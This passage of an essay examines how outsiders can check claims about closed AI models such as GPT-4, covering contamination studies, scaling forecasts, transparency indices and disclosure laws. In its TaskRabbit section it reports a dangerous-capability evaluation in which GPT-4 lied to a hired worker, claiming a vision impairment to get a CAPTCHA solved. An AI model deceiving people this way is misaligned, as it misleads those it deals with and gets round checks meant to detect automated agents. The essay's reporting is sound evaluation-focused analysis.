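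This comparison is useful because if popular problems were easier in ways that the difficulty rating misses, popularity should have helped on new problems too. The effect on Codeforces was small, however. A multiplier of 1.045 would raise an even chance of passing a test case only to 51.1%. The effect was larger on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, where the multiplier was 1.478 before the cutoff and GPT-4 solved none of the later puzzles. Roberts and colleagues could not rule out that another factor affected both popularity and success, and OpenAI had said that GPT-4's training included a little data from after the cutoff.

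Other Microsoft researchers had already tried to answer the objection in the paper on GPT-4 that Bender and Hanna discussed on their podcast. They tested the model on 100 problems that had appeared on LeetCode, a site for practicing job-interview questions, after 8 October 2022. GPT-4 performed at about the human level. This is decent evidence that it could solve some problems it had not seen, but LeetCode does not require problems to be new. Users submit questions from real interviews, and versions of these may have been online for years. *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code* (2024) reports that in another test on 100 LeetCode problems, GPT-4 solved every problem from before September 2021 within five attempts, but significantly fewer of the later ones.

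GPT-4 could evidently write some new programs, but far fewer than its success on old problems suggested. These findings cast doubt on results from tests that were already online, though they do not overturn OpenAI's own Codeforces result, because OpenAI had used recent problems and reported a poor rating. Outsiders could compare results from before and after the training cutoff only where a site kept publishing similar, dated questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to do this for the exams outside programming. For those exams, the lack of access to the training data was a real obstacle, because with it they could have searched for the LSAT questions, including reworded ones.

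### The scaling forecast

Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun its forecast of GPT-4's loss. OpenAI made the forecast by extending the curve L(C) = aC^b + c from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Since b is negative, the term aC^b shrinks as the computation C grows. If b were −0.10 (an invented value), ten thousand times as much computation would shrink that term to 10,000^−0.10 ≈ 0.40 of its former size. An estimate of −0.09 would give 0.44 instead, which is about 10% too high. Because a small error in b has such a large effect over this distance, an accurate forecast is a real achievement.

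OpenAI plotted computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's total. Call that total G and the fraction x, so that C = xG. The curve becomes

L = (aG^b)x^b + c

A reader can estimate b, c and the product aG^b from the plotted points, but not a and G separately. So they can confirm that the curve passes close to GPT-4's point, but cannot use the curve to predict another model's loss from its known computation.

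The other reason outsiders cannot check the loss is that OpenAI measured it on its internal code, which they do not have. OpenAI had a good reason to use this code, because GPT-4 had not been trained on it and so could not have memorized it. But OpenAI could have repeated the measurement on public text newer than its training data.

The forecast for HumanEval, the set of Python problems, looks more open because the problems are public. OpenAI fitted a second curve,

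−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^−k

where E is the average over a group of problems and α and k are positive constants. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It plotted only the third-easiest group, and wrote that the others came out almost as well except for the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Outsiders could give GPT-4 the same problems, but to repeat the forecast they would also need the smaller models, which OpenAI did not release with the report.

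The forecast was probably genuine. OpenAI admitted that the forecast missed on the easiest group of problems, and described a task on which results had worsened as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. But OpenAI chose which curves to publish, so readers cannot know whether it tried others that failed.

### The TaskRabbit test

Before the release, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In a short example in the system card, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. OpenAI did not include the instructions GPT-4 was given or mention any human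 help, so a reader could easily suppose that GPT-4 had thought of hiring someone and done it alone.

ARC's evaluation team, now the separate organization METR, later published a fuller account, *The TaskRabbit example*. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a payment card. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher carried out its typed commands and described the resulting pages to it. When a CAPTCHA blocked the login, GPT-4 proposed passing the job to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced this proposal with a hint that the TaskRabbit worker could solve CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 asked the worker for help. The worker solved one, and asked whether the customer was a robot when a second appeared. The second CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted the answer, and the researcher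 ended the test.

The researchers therefore came up with the plan to hire someone, and the attempt failed. The deception is stronger evidence. The published transcript contains no instruction to claim a disability, and GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot. The false name may have influenced it to hide this, and outsiders cannot rule out other influences because the evaluators withheld the exact wording of their prompts.

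The evaluators helped because they wanted to explore abilities just beyond what models could then do, which was sensible, and in later tests they stopped helping a model that got stuck. OpenAI also warned that the examples in the system card were cherry-picked, and it reported ARC's overall finding that the versions tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. The example was more misleading than this conclusion. A few more sentences about the procedure would have corrected the misleading impression without revealing anything about how OpenAI built GPT-4. Outsiders still could not have repeated the test exactly, because ARC had used early versions of the model, not the one OpenAI released.

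### Results that anyone can check

Outsiders can check some of what a model produces without trusting its developer. For example, a model might propose a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem. Given a network with a numerical weight on each link, the task is to find the set of links that connects every point with the lowest total weight. Researchers have a fast method for checking whether the algorithm's answer for any one network is correct.

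A competent reader could check the algorithm by following a proof that it always finds a tree with the lowest total weight and never takes more steps than claimed. This would not require knowing the model's size or training data. Contamination could not make the theorem false either, because the algorithm would still work even if every step came from the training data.

GPT-4's programs could be checked, much as a proof can, because Codeforces runs each submission on test cases. Outsiders doubted whether success on old problems would carry over to new ones. A correct proof would leave similar questions open. Readers could not tell from it how many attempts failed first, how much computation the successful one took, how often the same model produces a convincing proof that is wrong, or which ideas were new and which came from the training data.

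Most claims in the GPT-4 report are harder to check than a proof. For example, a grader scores a legal essay by judgment, so checking the score requires knowing who graded it and by what rubric.

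## Studies of disclosure and of research on closed models

Researchers had a similar argument before GPT-4. In January 2020, a Google Health team reported in *Nature* that its model could detect breast cancer in X-rays better than radiologists in some settings. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* that the missing code and details undermined the study's scientific value. Google's team had said the code depended too heavily on internal systems to release, and had omitted settings needed to retrain the model, such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights) for two of its three networks. The critics called the result "a promotion of a closed technology", much as Bender later called OpenAI's report ad copy.

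Google's team supplied the missing settings in an addendum. The team pointed out that researchers could apply for its largest dataset and that another group had already published results on it. It could not share the other dataset because it did not own it. It still declined to release the model, which regulators would probably class as a medical device, or the remaining code, which it thought had little scientific value to outsiders. The critics got part of what they wanted through a journal. OpenAI published the GPT-4 report itself, so no editor could press it for an addendum.

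Machine-learning conferences had begun to act by then. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a checklist on which authors state whether they provide code, data and training settings. Joelle Pineau, who also signed the comment on Google's study, led the effort. She and her colleagues later reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) cites an older survey of 400 AI papers, only 8% of which shared source code. The samples differ, but sharing code had evidently become more common. However, the checklist applies only to people who submit papers, and the companies with the strongest models were increasingly not submitting them.

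### Models that change or disappear

Secrecy also affects other people's research, because researchers who study a model through an API cannot keep a copy of it. Days after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model. Liesenfeld and colleagues found at least 100 papers whose results depended on it. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the company would then decide who could check published work.

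The next month Anna Rogers and nine other researchers, including Luccioni, published *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (2023). A baseline is an existing method that a new one has to beat, and reviewers had started asking authors to compare their methods with ChatGPT. Rogers and her colleagues argued that such a comparison reveals little about the methods, because if ChatGPT does better, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the cause is a better design, more training data or test questions that were in that data. One can reply that a person choosing a tool only needs to know which works better. But Rogers and her colleagues proposed only that reviewers stop requiring the comparison, and did not oppose studying closed models.

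In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 to measure how much a model could change under the same name. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

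Narayanan and Kapoor found flaws in both measures. All the numbers tested were prime, so a model would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime", without checking any of them. Chen's team later added 500 numbers that were not prime, so that guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. In the programming test, the June version had put formatting marks around its code, and Chen's team ran the output without removing them. With the marks removed, more of the June programs worked than of the March programs.

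The study shows that the same prompt could give very different results three months later, which is enough to make a replication fail. It does not show that GPT-4 became worse overall.

OpenAI addresses this problem with snapshots, dated versions of a model that stay fixed. It first promised to support the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 for three months but kept it available for years. In September 2025 it announced that it would shut this snapshot down on 26 March 2026. Unless OpenAI changed that plan, outsiders can no longer query the public version closest to the one in the report, so they cannot rerun Martínez's bar exam or the Codeforces tests on it. A milder version of the problem affects comparisons within OpenAI's own documents. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that scores for earlier models come from recent snapshots and "may vary slightly" from those it published before.

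Researchers using closed models can also damage the tests they rely on. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), by Simone Balloccu and three colleagues, reviewed 255 papers and found 212 of them relevant. In 90 of those, about 42%, researchers had entered test data through ChatGPT's web interface, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. The review estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 benchmarks within a year. This makes Ernest Davis's worry about users' experiments more plausible, though it does not establish that OpenAI trained on any of the examples. Researchers could have avoided most of the exposure by using the API, whose inputs OpenAI had stopped using for training by default in March 2023.

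### Stanford's transparency index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much companies disclose about their foundation models (large models, such as GPT-4, that people can adapt to many uses). They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. The "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labor and computation. The "model" indicators cover its properties, tests and release, and the "downstream" ones cover its use and the company's policies.

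For the newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) let companies submit a report on their flagship model and compiled reports for six important companies that did not. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then clarify their disclosures or contest the scores, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

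On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, OpenAI scored 48 in 2023 and 49 in 2024, both times for GPT-4, and 35 in 2025 for its model o3. The first score placed it third of ten companies. *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), nevertheless singles out OpenAI as an example of declining transparency. OpenAI could still rank third because a company can earn points for its usage policies and safety tests while withholding nearly everything about how it built the model.

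The scores for individual indicators are more useful here than the total. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), a scored report on GPT-4 by the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives zeros for the size and sources of the training data, the computation and the carbon emissions. For these and at least six other zeros, the scorers simply quoted OpenAI's sentence about what it was withholding. OpenAI did get one point because the hardware belonged to Microsoft Azure and another for a footnote about data annotators' working conditions, and each counts as much as a list of data sources would have.

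The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41, down from 58 the year before. OpenAI earned at most 3 of the 34 upstream points and none for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. IBM scored 95. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) identifies IBM as the only company that described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it and gave outside bodies such as auditors access to it. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

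The fall in the average is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it looks, because Wan's team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and deliberately made several stricter. Fourteen of the 19 companies the team contacted in 2024 submitted reports, but only seven of 23 did in 2025. Rankings within a year are easier to compare, and among the six companies scored in every edition, OpenAI dropped from second to fifth. A few changes did occur because companies stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs gave figures for computation, energy and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still had one of the three highest scores.

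An index of this kind records whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true or whether readers can use it. Companies can even earn some points by saying they lack a piece of information and naming who has it. The index is also not an independent test of Bender's standards. Its designers drew on the data statement that she and Friedman proposed, Kapoor is one of its authors, and Narayanan sits on its advisory board. The index's scores are good evidence that companies leave out information Bender wants, but they don't measure how much the omissions matter.

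### The four omissions in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Its "Model Data and Training" section is much shorter than its treatment of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The section with the same name in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, takes up about a page. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives an example of the usual wording, describing "diverse datasets" from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers.

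OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written to comply with European law, is more informative. It covers that model and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which presumably include GPT-6.2 Astra. The table uses Bender's four omissions to compare this summary with a 2025 report on OLMo 2, a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

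| Bender's omission | OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra and later releases | Ai2's report on OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Broad size ranges and types of source; one public dataset named | Full datasets released |
| Carbon footprint | Not given | Estimated at about 150 metric tons of CO₂ for two models |
| Architecture | Types of input and output only | Complete, with weights |
| Training method | Some uses of synthetic data, no procedure | Settings, code and intermediate versions of the model |

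The European form asks only about data, so the other blanks in OpenAI's column do not break the law. OpenAI disclosed more about its data than it had for GPT-4. It trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The training data included text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and synthetic data from models including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reported that it may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings, so researchers still have reason to be careful about typing test questions into ChatGPT.

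But someone deciding whether the model suits a particular group of users would learn little. OpenAI describes the languages as "multilingual, with strong English coverage", which doesn't show how much Nigerian English or Latvian the data contains. The size ranges have no upper limit, so the text could be 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion.

Because Ai2 released the data and code for OLMo 2, a researcher can search the training data for a test question, or train the model again without a suspect document and see what changes. Ai2 did the same for its successor, Olmo 3, in November 2025. Such releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open models and finds that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. It also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training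 code.

### What a developer should owe

People who accept that the GPT-4 report was poor science can still doubt that OpenAI owed anyone a better one. On this view, a company owes its users evidence that its product is safe and works, but doesn't have to disclose how the product was made. Google's team made a similar argument in 2020. It argued that medical technology has to remain a sustainable business, and suggested a parallel with drugs and medical devices. Patients want to know whether a drug works and what its side effects are, but they don't need to know the details of how it is manufactured.

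This seems right about much of what OpenAI withheld. A lawyer choosing a model would gain more from a well-designed test of legal work than from the model's parameter count. But the parallel with medicine supports some disclosure. A drug company has to give a regulator extensive data before it can sell a drug, and Google's team planned to work with regulators before its model reached patients. OpenAI faced no comparable approval process for GPT-4. Its evidence of performance also had gaps unrelated to the recipe, as with the bar exam percentile. As Marcus argued, a company that keeps its recipe secret has to give up some scientific credit.

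Peer review can lead companies that want scientific credit for their models to disclose more about them. In September 2025 Nature published a paper on DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 after eight experts had reviewed it. In response to the reviews, DeepSeek toned down language that described the model in human terms and added details about the kinds of training data, contamination and safety. It also disclosed that training R1 had cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the model it was built on. When reviewers asked about reports that R1 had been trained on output from OpenAI's models, DeepSeek denied deliberately copying their reasoning but acknowledged that its web data might include text generated by those models.

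DeepSeek made these disclosures without having to publish its training data, so review can produce useful information from a company that keeps important secrets. It helped that anyone could download R1 and test it. But review was slow. The paper appeared about eight months after the model, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in under eleven weeks. A company could avoid most of this delay by submitting its methods and tests for review before release, but it would have to show reviewers an unreleased product.

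Full openness, of the kind Ai2 practices, helps science most because it doesn't depend on a few reviewers asking the right questions. It also gives competitors everything, and publishing the weights makes misuse harder to prevent. Fully open models have also generally been smaller and weaker than the best closed ones, so a finding about OLMo 2 may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers who want to understand the strongest models still have to study some whose internals they cannot inspect. Publishing only the weights does not guarantee much disclosure about the rest of a model's development. DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, scored 32 on the 2025 index, three points below OpenAI.

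Government institutes can test a closed model without revealing its design to rivals. The UK's AI Security Institute did some of the outside testing that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, including tests of its alignment and of how well people can monitor its reasoning. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had similarly proposed that researchers who cannot publish their medical data should at least give a few independent investigators access to verify the analysis. The case for this approach is strongest where publishing the details really would be dangerous. But other scientists have to trust the testers, and the testers depend on the access they get. An institute that can only query the model, for example, cannot search the training data for test questions.

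The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. They must also document the model's architecture, training process, data and energy use, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. The two disclosures cover nearly everything on Bender's list, but the public sees only the summary. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

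The threat of enforcement seems to have had some effect. The duty to publish a summary had applied to new models since August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that December, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission's new powers began. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July. OpenAI dated the summary for GPT-6 Astra the day before the model went on sale in Europe.

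California's training-data law, in force since January 2026, is less demanding. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including their sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Developers do not have to release the data or describe the model.

How much developers disclose under these laws will depend on how strictly officials interpret them. In its template, the Commission asks large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, measured by amount of content taken. In that part of the form, OpenAI lists only kinds of site, such as "document-hosting and sharing services", and names no domains.
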